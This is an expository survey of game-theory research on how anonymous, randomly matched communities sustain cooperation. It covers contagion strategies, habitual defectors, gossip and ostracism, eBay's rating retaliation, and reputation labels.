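Ellison's result holds when the population is fixed and mistakes become increasingly rare, but not when the rate of mistakes is fixed and the population grows. At the same rate of one mistake per player every 1,000 periods, 10,000 players would make an average of ten mistakes per period, and each amnesty would immediately give way to a new breakdown. Wolitzky notes that Ellison's argument fails even if ε falls as N grows, keeping the expected number of mistakes per period, Nε, constant. The result is therefore much less reassuring for a city than for a village. It also covers only mistakes that are independent from one period to the next, which excludes players who always defect.

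### When punishing is costly today

In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim who defects gains something today, but customers who defect often don't. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, study a market where M sellers and M buyers meet randomly and anonymously. The seller chooses high or low effort, and the buyer chooses a high-priced or low-priced product without seeing the seller's choice. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell.

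| | Buyer chooses high-priced | Buyer chooses low-priced |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes high effort | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Seller makes low effort | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Low effort always gives the seller a higher immediate payoff, so in a single meeting the seller makes low effort and the buyer chooses the low-priced product. Now suppose everyone follows a plain contagion strategy and a seller cheats a buyer in the first period. In the next period the buyer has only a 1/M chance of meeting the same seller, and she expects high effort from anyone else. Choosing the high-priced product gives her an average payoff of (2M − 3)/M, compared with (M − 1)/M for the low-priced one. With 100 sellers, that is 1.97 against 0.99. Punishing by choosing the low-priced product would also make an honest seller switch to low effort, which would hurt her later. She therefore has no reason to punish, and Deb and González-Díaz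 prove that plain contagion fails for every discount factor once M exceeds 2.

Ellison's repairs don't solve this problem, because they reduce only the future cost of punishing. The buyer needs to believe that most sellers have already stopped making an effort. Deb and González-Díaz produce this belief by delaying the punishment. If nobody cheats, the game has three phases:

1. For a long trust-building phase, sellers make high effort and buyers choose the high-priced product.
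2. For a shorter second phase, buyers still choose the high-priced product but sellers make low effort.
3. From then on, both sides cooperate as in the first phase.

A buyer who receives low effort in the first phase does not react until the second phase begins, and then chooses the low-priced product forever. Anyone who meets a deviation in the second or third phase stops cooperating immediately and permanently.

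The buyer is willing to wait because she thinks that only one seller is cheating, so punishing earlier would gain her nothing. In the second phase, she is willing to punish because she expects nearly all the other buyers to start punishing at the same time, so holding back would preserve very little cooperation. She expects this because the equilibrium specifies that anyone who meets a deviation assumes that a seller first cheated in period 1. That seller would keep cheating, since it is profitable in the meantime and cooperation would later collapse whatever he did, and over a long first phase he would meet nearly every buyer. The low-priced product is also better for her in the current period, because sellers make low effort throughout the second phase.

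The second phase has to last for some time because of one unlikely case. A buyer who received low effort in every period of the first phase must have met the same seller each time, so she knows that no other buyer has seen him cheat. Keeping this secret would not prevent a breakdown in the third phase, because the seller doesn't know that he has met only her and will go on cheating then. She therefore takes the better payoff while the second phase lasts.

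Buyers get −1 in each period of the second phase, but this makes little difference to the lifetime payoffs of very patient players. For a class of games that includes this one, Deb and González-Díaz show that sufficiently patient players in a large enough community can come close to any outcome that is better for both sides than a strict one-shot equilibrium. Unlike Ellison's threads, the phases do not have to fit one particular discount factor. The weak point is the assumption about period 1. Sequential equilibrium allows it because it lets early mistakes be much more likely than later ones, but a real buyer whose first bad purchase came after years of good ones might just as reasonably conclude that this seller had slipped once.

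Players can use much simpler plans if the equilibrium only has to be approximate, meaning that nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating. In *Uniform Folk Theorems in Repeated Anonymous Random Matching Games*, Deb, González Díaz and Renault (2013) divide time into longer and longer blocks. Anyone who meets a deviation punishes until the end of the block, and then everybody starts over. Near the end of a block a player can profit from cheating, but only slightly. These plans work in general games, even if players have different discount factors that they keep private. Deb, González Díaz and Renault argue that people follow social norms unless they stand to gain a lot by breaking them, so an approximate equilibrium is a reasonable standard.

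### Unequal outcomes

Under contagion, everyone suffers for one person's offence. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) show in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* that anonymous players have an alternative. They prove that the folk theorem holds in sequential equilibrium for payoffs that are feasible under anonymity. The theorem requires no records, communication or public random draws, and it allows unequal payoffs and matching in which some pairs meet more often than others. Its only condition on the game itself is the technical one that the set of possible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

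Wolitzky explains how players can have individual incentives even when they are anonymous. Suppose one designated player is supposed to defect for T periods while everyone else cooperates. If a second player also starts to defect, the others can detect it by counting the defections they meet. In a community of 100 players, a cooperator would expect to meet about 10 defections over 1,000 periods with one defector and about 20 with two. The full construction is complicated and has little in common with contagion. It shows what is possible when players are extremely patient, but it would be surprising if any real community behaved this way.

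The folk theorem implies that anonymous players can sustain very unequal arrangements. *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* (Dal Bó, 2007) gives an example, which is easiest to follow when everyone can see all actions. Four players are matched at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two matched players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −3. One player, the king, always defects. The other three, the serfs, cooperate with everyone, including the king. If anyone deviates, all four defect forever.

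The king gets 4 in every period. A serf loses 3 when meeting the king and earns 2 when meeting either of the other serfs, for an average of 1/3 per period. A serf facing the king could refuse to cooperate and get 0 today, but would then get 0 forever. Submitting is worth more if δ is at least 0.9.

A king with only one subject could not do as well. A single serf earns nothing elsewhere, so the king would have to cooperate at least three-fifths of the time to leave the serf with a payoff of at least 0, and could earn no more than 2.8 per period on average. With several serfs, their gains from cooperating with each other offset what the king takes. Community enforcement can therefore support more exploitation than any fixed pair could.

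This arrangement depends on punishing the innocent. If the community punished only the disobedient serf, each obedient serf would earn 0 from that serf, 2 from the other obedient one and −3 from the king, an average of −1/3, and might prefer to disobey too. The number of people who can live at the others' expense is also limited, because any player can guarantee 0 by always defecting. Cooperators will therefore tolerate free-riders only if free-riders make up no more than 1/(1 + ℓ) of their partners. In Dal Bó's game ℓ is 1.5 in normalised payoffs, so the limit is two partners in five.

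Dal Bó's serfs can all see who the king is. Under anonymity, a serf who meets a defection cannot tell the king from a rebel, so cooperation under a plain contagion strategy would collapse the first time the king defected. The folk theorem of Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky nevertheless implies that patient anonymous players can get arbitrarily close to the same payoffs. The theorem's counting method works because everyone knows in advance how many defectors there should be.

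## What a few players who always defect do to cooperation

In a real community, nobody knows in advance how many people will always defect. Ellison warned in 1994 that one such "crazy" player would defeat contagion strategies, and that it is implausible to assume a large population has none. Game theorists call a player who always takes the same action a commitment type. Suppose each of 1,000 players has an independent 5% chance of being a habitual defector, and everyone else follows the contagion strategy. About 95% of the players cooperate in the first period. Each continues only after meeting another cooperator, so the share falls to 90% in the second period, 44% in the fifth and 4% in the seventh. Amnesties would not help, because the habitual defectors would start a new breakdown after each one.

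In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove that no strategy can sustain cooperation in a large anonymous population if each player has the same fixed chance of always defecting. As the population grows, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches 0, the payoff from mutual defection, however patient the players are. Such a result, in which even patient players can sustain almost no cooperation, is called an anti-folk theorem.

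### Passing for a habitual defector

The proof starts from a rational player who considers defecting in every period. If the player does so and n of the others are habitual defectors, the population will behave exactly as if it contained n + 1 habitual defectors. The only evidence would be one extra defector, and the other players don't know how many to expect.

If each of 1,000 players has a 5% chance of being a habitual defector, the number of habitual defectors has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7. Adding one more defector shifts this distribution up by one. The total variation distance Δ, which is the largest change in the probability of any event, is then about 0.06. For example, the chance of having more than 50 habitual defectors rises by about six percentage points.

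Suppose the community can count defectors, and the rational players cooperate if at most 50 people defect but otherwise all defect forever. Your own defection changes what the others do only if exactly 50 of them are habitual defectors, which has a probability of about 6%. With g = ℓ = 0.5, you would then lose about 0.9 per period. If there are fewer than 50, which happens nearly half the time, you gain 0.5 in every period. Your expected gain is therefore about 0.24 per period, and your expected loss is about 0.05. A higher cutoff would make cheating even safer, while a cutoff low enough to deter you would mean that the community hardly ever cooperated.

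The same reasoning limits every other strategy. Someone who always defects earns between 0 and 1 + g per period on average, so one extra defector can lower this person's expected payoff by at most (1 + g)Δ. If habitual defectors earned more than rational players by a larger margin than that, a rational player would gain by imitating them. But whenever a rational player cooperates, they earn less than a defector in the same population, by at least the smaller of g and ℓ. Let x be the share of the time that rational players cooperate, with later periods discounted. Then

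x · min(g, ℓ) ≤ (1 + g)Δ.

With g = ℓ = 0.5, x can be at most 3Δ. The table shows this limit when each player has a 5% chance of being a habitual defector.

| Players (N) | Expected habitual defectors | Δ | Upper limit on cooperation by rational players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.18 | 54% of the time |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.058 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.018 | 5.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.0018 | 0.5% |

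Patience doesn't help because the discount factor does not appear in the inequality. If habitual defectors are a small minority, Δ depends mainly on their expected number m and is roughly 1/√(2πm). A population of a million with 50 expected defectors, or one person in 20,000, therefore has the same 17% limit as the population of 1,000. With one expected defector, Δ is about 0.37 and the inequality places no limit on cooperation in this example.

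The theorem holds even if everybody observes every action in every match, because players who can't recognise a cheater when they meet one can punish that cheater only by punishing everyone. It also holds if some pairs meet somewhat more often than others. With g = 0.5, it is enough that no pair is more than about 1.22 times as likely to meet as any other.

Uncertainty about the number of defectors is essential. If everyone knew there were exactly 50, a 51st would stand out, as under the counting method of Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, and Δ would be 1.

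### When players recognise each other

When players know their partners' names, they can punish a cheater and spare everyone else, and bilateral punishment is enough to sustain cooperation if pairs meet often. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky ask whether third parties can punish cheaters when pairs seldom meet. They again give each player a fixed, independent chance of always defecting, and assume that players learn only what their own partners do. As (1 − δ)N grows without limit, the average payoff approaches 0 in every Nash equilibrium.

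Community enforcement is difficult here because third parties would need a lot of information. If about 50 of 1,000 players habitually defect, somebody is always defecting, so players need to know who. Marking each of N players as good or bad takes N bits, or the answers to N yes-or-no questions. A match gives a player only one bit about others' behaviour, since the partner either cooperates or defects. Players could use their actions as a code to pass on what they have learned, but each action would still convey only one bit. A player therefore needs a number of periods proportional to N to learn enough about everyone.

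If (1 − δ)N is large, that is too late to affect anyone's behaviour today. For example, 1,000 people who play once a month need about 83 years to receive 1,000 bits each. If they discount the future at 5% a year, a reward 83 years away is worth less than 2% of the same reward today. Contagion is much faster because everybody passes on the same bit.

The proof measures how much one player's type can influence what another player sees. In a majority vote among N people, one person's vote decides the outcome with a probability of order 1/√N. A history of k bits depends most on individuals when the population is split into k groups and each bit records one group's majority. A single person then changes the history with a probability of order √(k/N). After t matches a player has seen at most 2t bits, including their own actions, and periods much later than 1/(1 − δ) barely affect today's decision.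 One player's average influence on another is therefore of order 1/√((1 − δ)N). When this influence is small, always defecting hardly changes how others treat a player.

This argument applies even if players see who met whom in every period, so it covers more strategies than they could actually use. But the limit it gives is loose. With g = ℓ = 0.5 and a 5% chance of being a habitual defector, rational players can cooperate at most about 18/√((1 − δ)N) of the time. This limit falls below 1 only when (1 − δ)N exceeds about 325, which would take roughly 77,000 people if they played once a month. Bilateral punishment already fails when (1 − δ)N is a little above 2, so between about 2 and 325 neither result determines what players can achieve.

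| How often a given pair meets | (1 − δ)N | What rational players can sustain without communication or records |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Close to 0 | Cooperation with each other, through bilateral punishment |
| Occasionally | Moderate | Sometimes partial cooperation, but typically not every mutually beneficial outcome |
| Hardly ever | Very large | Almost no cooperation |

Adding a fixed number of signals would only move the problem to larger populations. Suppose that each player also sees the latest action of nine randomly chosen people. At ten bits per month, collecting 1,000 bits takes about eight years instead of 83, but a population of 10,000 requires 10,000 bits, which again takes 83 years. Wolitzky points out that the theorem still holds with any number of such signals that does not grow with N, including signals about the average level of cooperation. Letting partners exchange messages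 from a short, fixed list doesn't help, for the same reason. A signal about your next partner is different because you then need to know about only one person instead of all N.

### Information per player

The limit on cooperation also applies, in a more general form, to groups that don't interact in pairs. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies groups whose members sometimes make mistakes and all see the same public signal. Without mistakes, a single bit of information could support cooperation in a group of any size. An alarm could ring whenever anyone defected, and everyone would then stop cooperating. But if each of 1,000 people defects by accident 1% of the time, the alarm rings in all but about one period in 23,000, so one deliberate defection makes almost no difference to the chance that it rings.

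They measure the available information by its channel capacity C, the most that the signal can reduce uncertainty about what the players did. A signal with M possible values has a capacity of at most log₂ M bits. The average gain from cheating that any equilibrium can deter is at most a constant times

√( (δ/(1 − δ)) · (C/N) ).

The constant depends on how often players make mistakes and how much their payoffs can vary. Cooperation is impossible if the discount rate 1 − δ is much larger than C/N, the number of bits per player. The proof builds on a bound in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), which relates the strength of players' incentives to how much they discount the future, how precise monitoring is and how much payoffs vary.

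This necessary condition is within a factor of log N of a sufficient one. Suppose an inspector checks each player with probability C/N in every period and publishes the results. Players can then sustain any outcome that is better by a clear margin than what they would get without future incentives, as long as (1 − δ)N log N/C is small.

The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers, has this kind of information. It monitors its members' sales and can search a suspect's sugar shack, impound syrup and impose fines. If it could only punish all its members equally, for example by starting a price war, they would have to be implausibly patient to keep cooperating, because 1/(1 − δ) would have to grow almost exponentially with N.

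Under random matching, the total amount of information grows with the population because every match produces its own observations. If all the rational players cooperate in the first period, the community's combined observations are already enough to identify every habitual defector. But each player observes only their own match, and without communication the information spreads too slowly.

### When the community can punish a defector alone

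Recognising a cheater helps only if the community can make the cheater worse off than everyone else. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) extend their anonymous result to games in which players have the same opportunities but can treat each other differently. They call an action population dominant if anyone who takes it earns more than the population average, by an amount at least proportional to the share of players who act otherwise. If habitual defectors take such an action, a rational player can gain by imitating them, just as under anonymity. In a large population, nearly everyone therefore ends up taking it, even if they observe each other perfectly.

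Always defecting is not population dominant in the prisoner's dilemma when players recognise their partners. The other players can defect against a habitual defector and cooperate among themselves, which leaves the defector with a below-average payoff. If everyone observes all actions, sufficiently patient rational players can cooperate with each other despite the habitual defectors.

Rewards are less effective than punishments here. Suppose players can work for a public good or shirk, and can send each other money at a cost of one cent per dollar. A player who shirks and sends nothing still benefits from the others' work. The others can reward workers only with their own money, and they lose a little of it with each transfer, so they can't push the shirker below the average. Voluntary rewards therefore can't sustain the public good, but involuntary fines can. A rich sponsor who pays people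 to work can also sustain it, provided everyone knows that the sponsor is rational. Mailath and Postlewaite reached a similar negative conclusion in 1990 about voluntary payments for a public good in a single round.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also apply their result to help that benefits bystanders. Suppose that helping costs c and gives the partner b and every other player e. They conclude that cooperation collapses in large populations when e exceeds (b − c)/2, because a cheater still enjoys the benefits that others create. This does not follow, because with a fixed e the value of everyone's cooperation grows in proportion to N, while Δ shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Their working paper incorrectly states that Δ shrinks exponentially.

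A cutoff can then deter cheating. Take 1,000 players, c = 1, b = 3, e = 1.1 and a 5% chance that each player is a habitual defector. Suppose rational players cooperate as long as no more than 64 people defect in the first period and nobody else defects later. Someone who cheats from the start has a less than 1% chance of causing cooperation to collapse, but if it does, they lose more than 1,000 in every later period. The expected loss is nearly 8 per period, compared with a saving of 1 from cheating. Patient players would therefore cooperate about 98% of the time.

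### What each remedy changes

Both anti-folk theorems with habitual defectors describe populations without communication or records, and the obvious remedies each relax a different assumption.

| Remedy | Assumption it relaxes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Anonymity | Players can punish a cheater without punishing others |
| Smaller groups | Anyone may meet anyone | Each pair meets more often |
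| Lasting partnerships | A new draw in every period | A cheater loses a valuable partner |
| Gossip | One bit per match | Players can pass on information about many people at once |
| Records or labels | Players know only their own experience | Players can look up the next partner |

If the 1,000 people who play monthly split into ten groups of 100, (1 − δ)N falls from 4.2 to 0.42, which is low enough for bilateral punishment to work when g = 0.5. But they can no longer trade outside their group. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) also acknowledge this drawback in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, the first version of their work on habitual defectors.

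The results also depend on whether players become habitual defectors independently of one another. When players are anonymous, their types can be correlated as long as the number of defectors remains uncertain enough for one more to go unnoticed. When players recognise their partners, the proof relies more on independence, and correlated types require a larger (1 − δ)N. In the extreme case where either everybody or nobody is a habitual defector, a rational player knows that all the others are rational too, so contagion can again sustain cooperation.

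The information argument for recognised partners also depends on the same people defecting every time. If all players instead made independent mistakes in 5% of their matches, that argument would no longer apply, though contagion would still fail in a large population. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open how patient players would then have to be.

Gossip can restore cooperation even when habitual defectors remain, matching is still random, and the same two people hardly ever meet. But it works only if the number of bits in a message grows roughly in proportion to the population, so that a single conversation can cover the reputations of a substantial share of the population.

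## Gossip, and whether victims report truthfully

If players can talk, each can keep a blacklist of everyone known to have cheated. Suppose partners merge their blacklists before they play, then cooperate with anyone who isn't on the combined list. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that such lists can restore the cooperation that habitual defectors destroy when players can't communicate. The defectors soon appear on everybody's list, and the others keep cooperating with each other.

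### How fast word gets round

A victim tells the next partner about the cheater, both tell their next partners, and so on. The news spreads about as fast as contagion, and the cheater can barely slow it by keeping quiet. Partners exchange their whole blacklists, so long lists spread as fast as short ones. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that players can therefore cooperate if (1 − δ)log N is small, as under contagion, whereas under bilateral punishment they need (1 − δ)N to be small.

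The 1,000 people who play once a month and discount the future at 5% a year meet each other too rarely for bilateral punishment to work. With gossip and g = 0.5, a cheater could expect to find about ten victims before the other players heard about the cheating, and so earn about 15 in total, compared with about 240 for an honest player. Gossip's advantage over contagion is that people learn whom to punish.

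Simple blacklists are only an approximate equilibrium. A player who defects against a blacklisted partner would end up on the blacklist too, but this is easy to fix by listing only those who defect against a cooperator. A more serious flaw appears if a player learns that nearly everyone is a habitual defector and that only one other player is rational. The two will meet too seldom to make cooperation worthwhile. This is extremely unlikely, but players who think it might have happened, or that their partners might think so, could stop cooperating too.

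To get an exact equilibrium, Sugaya and Wolitzky have players continue to cooperate only after they learn that enough others are rational. Each piece of news carries the names of everyone who has passed it on, so players can check what a player did through a chain of people that excludes that player. The strategies make each player's payoff independent of what they report about others, so nobody gains by lying about others. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that these strategies are too complicated to describe real behaviour. The strategies also require players who are very patient relative to log N.

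### Why a victim might keep quiet

Ali and Miller (*Ostracism and Forgiveness*, 2016) hold patience fixed and ask how much cooperation honest gossip can support. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol form three pairs. Each pair meets at random times, λ times a year on average, and everyone discounts the future at a rate r per year. The ratio λ/r is the expected number of future meetings with one partner, discounted to today.

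When two players meet, each chooses how much effort to make. Effort a lowers a player's own payoff by a² and raises the partner's by a + a². If both choose a, each gets a. A player who makes no effort while the partner chooses a gets a + a², so the gain from cheating is a². That gain grows faster with effort than the benefit of cooperation does, so higher effort requires a stronger punishment.

Under bilateral punishment, a cheater loses a at every future meeting with the victim, which is worth λa/r today. Cheating does not pay as long as

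a² ≤ λa/r, or equivalently a ≤ λ/r.

Now suppose that everyone has to reveal everything they have done and seen. Under permanent ostracism, if Ann cheats Bob, both Bob and Carol will refuse to work with her from then on. Ann would lose two relationships instead of one, so the highest effort doubles to 2λ/r.

If people can choose what to reveal, Ann may meet Carol before Bob does and cheat her as well. Allowing for this, ostracism would still keep Ann honest up to an effort of

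(λ/r) · (r + 4λ)/(r + 3λ).

With λ = r, the limits are 1 under bilateral punishment, 2 with forced reports and 1.25 if Ann can hide what she did. So gossip still seems to help, provided Bob tells Carol the truth.

Suppose Ann has cheated Bob, and Bob now meets Carol, who has not heard about it. If he tells her, they both stop working with Ann. With only each other left as partners, they can sustain only the bilateral effort of 1. Bob gets 1 today and expects another 1 from future meetings, for a total of 2. If he says nothing, Carol will make an effort of 1.25, and Bob can shirk and get 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.81. He does better by cheating Carol, even if he never works with anyone again.

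In general, Bob gets a + a² from hiding the truth and λ/r + (λ/r)² from reporting it, so he is honest only if a is no higher than λ/r, the level that bilateral punishment could support anyway. Above that level, he hides the truth because reporting it would give Carol reason to trust him less, even though he is willing to punish Ann. Ann was one of the people who would have punished him, and once she is permanently excluded he has less reason to behave.

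Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism does no better than bilateral punishment in a group of any size. Suppose two innocent players work at stakes above the bilateral level, and every other player has cheated one of them since the two last met. If the victim admits this to his partner, the two have to lower their stakes. If he conceals it, he can cheat his partner at the old stakes. The result holds even though players in this model can withhold evidence but cannot invent it. Letting them lie freely would give them more ways to deviate.

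The proof depends on players having adjustable stakes. If the stakes were fixed, permanent ostracism would fail for a trivial reason. Once only two innocent players remained, they could cooperate only if bilateral punishment were enough at those stakes, and in that case ostracism would never have been needed.

The result is more convincing for small groups than for large ones. In a group of three, one act of cheating ends half of the victim's relationships. In a group of 100, it leaves him with 98 partners who could still punish him, so he has a strong reason to be honest unless the stakes are already close to the limit. The proof uses the case where he has lost all but one partner, which is similar to the unlikely event that undermines simple blacklists. A community that tolerates small departures from equilibrium might therefore do better than the theorem suggests.

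Making the times of meetings public solves Bob's problem, but giving people more chances to talk doesn't. If Carol knows that Bob has met Ann and has evidence of what happened, she can treat his silence as a sign that he is hiding something. This works only if the evidence covers what Bob and Ann did. If they can prove only that they met, both prefer to say that all went well.

### How forgiveness restores honest reports

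If Ann will eventually return, Bob has a reason not to cheat Carol, because he would risk being excluded himself when Ann comes back. In Ali and Miller's version of temporary ostracism, each player has a public clock that rings at random times. The others shun a cheater until the cheater's clock rings, and then forgive them.

Forgiveness also makes cheating less costly, because the cheater will be forgiven too. Consider the hardest case, in which only two of n players are innocent and they work at the bilateral level, λ/r. If clocks ring rarely, the net effect of forgiveness on their incentive to stay honest is proportional to

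(n − 2)/r² − 1/r² − (n − 2)/(r(r + 2λ)).

The first term is the value of working with the n − 2 guilty players once they return. The second is the loss of deterrence from a shorter punishment. The third comes from the chance to cheat returning players who have not yet heard the news. The total is positive if r < 2λ(n − 3), so this arrangement needs at least four players. With three players, the first two terms cancel and the third makes honesty less attractive.

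If λ = r, the conditions for this equilibrium imply that four players can raise their effort less than 1% above the bilateral level, even with the best rate of forgiveness, while 100 players can nearly double their effort. For three players, Ali and Miller construct a different equilibrium in which a cheater has to work for free before being readmitted, but they could not extend it to larger groups.

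Players must also return to good standing at different times. Under a general amnesty like Ellison's, Bob could cheat Carol and return at the same time as Ann. Ali and Miller show that their arrangement does no better than bilateral punishment under such an amnesty.

Field studies by Elinor Ostrom, Robert Ellickson and Avner Greif describe communities that readmit offenders, which earlier theories of ostracism had trouble explaining. Communities may do this to encourage victims to report honestly, or they might forgive because they sometimes punish people by mistake.

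### When only one side can cheat

Bob's temptation disappears if he has no way to cheat Carol. In *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, Ali and Miller (2022) study buyers and sellers who trade repeatedly and also talk to others on their own side of the market. The buyer chooses a payment, and the seller chooses a quality q, which is worth q to the buyer and costs the seller c(q), with each extra unit of quality costing more than the last.

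If the buyer and seller choose at the same time, either can cheat, and permanent ostracism again supports no more trade than bilateral punishment. If the buyer pays first, only the seller can cheat, because if the buyer pays too little, the seller can deliver nothing. Buyers then have no reason to hide what a seller did, and permanent ostracism works as well as it would if everyone had to tell the truth.

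The ratio c(q)/q measures how much trade players can sustain. Higher quality raises the ratio and tempts the seller more. The table gives the highest possible ratio with 100 buyers and 100 sellers if every pair meets at rate λ = r. The last figure is approximate.

| Who can cheat | Who punishes | Highest c(q)/q |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers and sellers | Only the victim | 0.25 |
| Buyers and sellers | Everyone who hears (permanent ostracism) | 0.25 |
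| Only sellers | Only the victim | 0.5 |
| Only sellers | Everyone who hears (permanent ostracism) | 0.96 |

Having the buyer pay first raises the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 even without gossip, and gossip accounts for the rest of the increase. Ali and Miller suggest that legal enforcement on one side of a market can therefore make informal enforcement on the other side more effective. They mention a manufacturer whose suppliers had to honour detailed contracts, while the manufacturer could take a supplier's innovation and give the work to someone else. It set up a "Supplier Council" where suppliers could talk to each other.

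The argument fails if the same people sometimes buy and sometimes sell. A buyer who knows that others have cheated could then hide it and cheat the next time they sell. Honesty is also only weakly optimal, because a buyer's report does not affect the buyer's own payoff. Slight inconvenience, or fear that the seller will retaliate, would be enough to stop buyers from reporting.

### How many people need to talk

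Ahn and Suominen (1999), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, had already studied a market in which only sellers can cheat. In each period, M buyers meet M sellers at random. Each buyer also watches N other trades, and N other buyers watch that buyer's trade. Before buying, each buyer asks these N spectators whether they know anything bad about the seller.

Let b be the chance that a buyer learns of one particular past offence by the current seller. A seller who always cheats will find that a buyer t periods later has heard nothing with probability (1 − b)^t. Cheating is then worth (1 + g)/(1 − (1 − b)δ), compared with 1/(1 − δ) for honesty, so it does not pay as long as

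b ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ.

With g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, buyers need to learn of an offence only about 5.6% of the time. If they relied only on what they saw themselves, b would be (N + 1)/M, and each of 1,000 buyers would have to watch 55 other trades per period. If they also ask their spectators, watching seven is enough. Each spectator has watched N + 1 trades each period, so together they can cover up to about N² trades. The required N therefore grows only in proportion to √M. With a million buyers, N is 239 if buyers ask their spectators and more than 55,000 if they don't.

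A seller who has already cheated might want to behave well for a while to protect what remains of her reputation. Ahn and Suominen deal with this by using public random draws to make the punishment milder, as Ellison did. Buyers are willing to report honestly. A buyer who saw a seller cheat expects her to keep cheating whatever he says, so he is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and Ahn and Suominen assume that he tells the truth. A buyer strictly prefers not to slander an honest seller, because she would lose a sale, start cheating and perhaps cheat him later.

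Buyers may be less willing to pay for information. If every seller were honest, nobody would pay to watch other trades, and sellers could cheat safely. Ahn and Suominen show that when watching is costly and M exceeds δ/(g(1 − δ)), which is 18 in the example, some sellers must supply low quality in any equilibrium where buyers punish only the guilty. In the equilibrium they construct, the share of bad sellers rises with M and with the cost of watching. Above a certain cost, buyers no longer risk buying from sellers they don't know, and trade collapses.

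### Retaliation on eBay

On eBay, buyers usually pay before the seller ships the goods, so it is mainly sellers who can cheat. In the market model, buyers would be willing to report cheating. But until May 2008 eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other and published each rating immediately, so a seller could respond to a complaint by giving the buyer a bad rating.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left ratings. If they had decided independently, both would have left ratings in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Part of this reciprocity was useful, because a seller could encourage a satisfied buyer to leave a rating by offering one in return.

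When a buyer and seller both left bad ratings, the timing suggests that many sellers were retaliating, though some deals may have disappointed both sides. The seller rated second in more than 85% of these cases. A seller's negative rating came a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer, compared with 2.98 days after a positive one.

Fear of retaliation probably also kept many buyers quiet. In Bolton and colleagues' sample of American transactions, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn. Dellarocas and Wood estimated in 2008 that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions. Their estimate relies on assumptions about why people leave no rating, but the gap is large. Unlike Bob, who hides the truth so that he can cheat Carol, these buyers probably just wanted to avoid retaliation.

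One solution is to publish neither rating until both sides have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed. RentACoder, a site where clients hire programmers, introduced this rule in 2005. Bolton and colleagues found that the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from an average of 0.62 to 0.21, although programmers also received fewer ratings.

eBay chose a different approach. In May 2007 it added detailed ratings of sellers, which it published only as averages so that sellers couldn't tell who had given them. Retaliation continued in the original system. According to Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, electronics sellers who received a negative or neutral rating first responded in kind 37% of the time. After a positive rating, they left a negative or neutral one only 0.04% of the time.

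In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings for buyers. eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) explained that fear of retaliation had prevented buyers from rating honestly, and that buyers who received bad ratings then traded less.

Hui and colleagues found that the share of negative ratings fell by 50%, low detailed ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%, even though complaining had become safer. The fall in disputes suggests that service improved. But eBay changed several other rules at about the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that one-sided ratings caused the whole improvement.

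Researchers disagree about what caused the improvement. In *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Anonymous Markets*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2013) followed a sample of sellers and found that detailed ratings rose, especially for those who had previously done badly, but that the number who left did not. They concluded that sellers were making more effort. Hui and colleagues attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or selling less. They argue that Klein and colleagues' sample contained too many established sellers, who were unlikely to leave. When they applied their own method to that sample, they still got 48% to 58%, partly because the method counts sellers who stay but sell less. Both explanations are consistent with honest reports making cheating less profitable.

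One-sided ratings also gave buyers a new way to exploit sellers, by threatening to leave a bad rating unless the seller provided more than the listing had promised. eBay asked sellers to report such threats and said it would remove the negative and neutral ratings left by any buyer it suspended. Ali and Miller cite work by Barron and Guo showing that this extortion can make reports dishonest and even cause cooperation to collapse.

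## What a record must show

Gossip has to cover everybody because players don't know whom they will meet next, whereas a player who can look up a new partner's record needs information about only that partner. Assume for now that anyone can consult these records for free and that they go back as far as necessary. The records can still fail to support cooperation if they omit the circumstances in which a player defected. Whether this omission matters depends on the payoffs, particularly on whether g is larger than ℓ.

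### Labels that a cheater can earn back

Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (*Social Norms and Random Matching Games*, 1995) and Kandori studied communities in which each player carries a label that the next partner can see. Kandori's examples are reputations, memberships and licences. After each match, a fixed rule gives both players new labels based only on what both did and the labels they had when they met.

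In the prisoner's dilemma, two labels can be enough. Suppose everyone starts out good and follows this plan:

| Who meets | What they do | Labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two good players | Both cooperate | Both good |
| A good and a bad player | The good player defects, the bad player cooperates | Both good |
| Two bad players | Both defect | Both good |

A good player becomes bad only by defecting against a good partner, and a bad player stays bad only by doing the same. A cheater who next meets a good player must therefore cooperate while that player defects before the community forgives them. If the next partner is also bad, the community forgives both, whatever they do.

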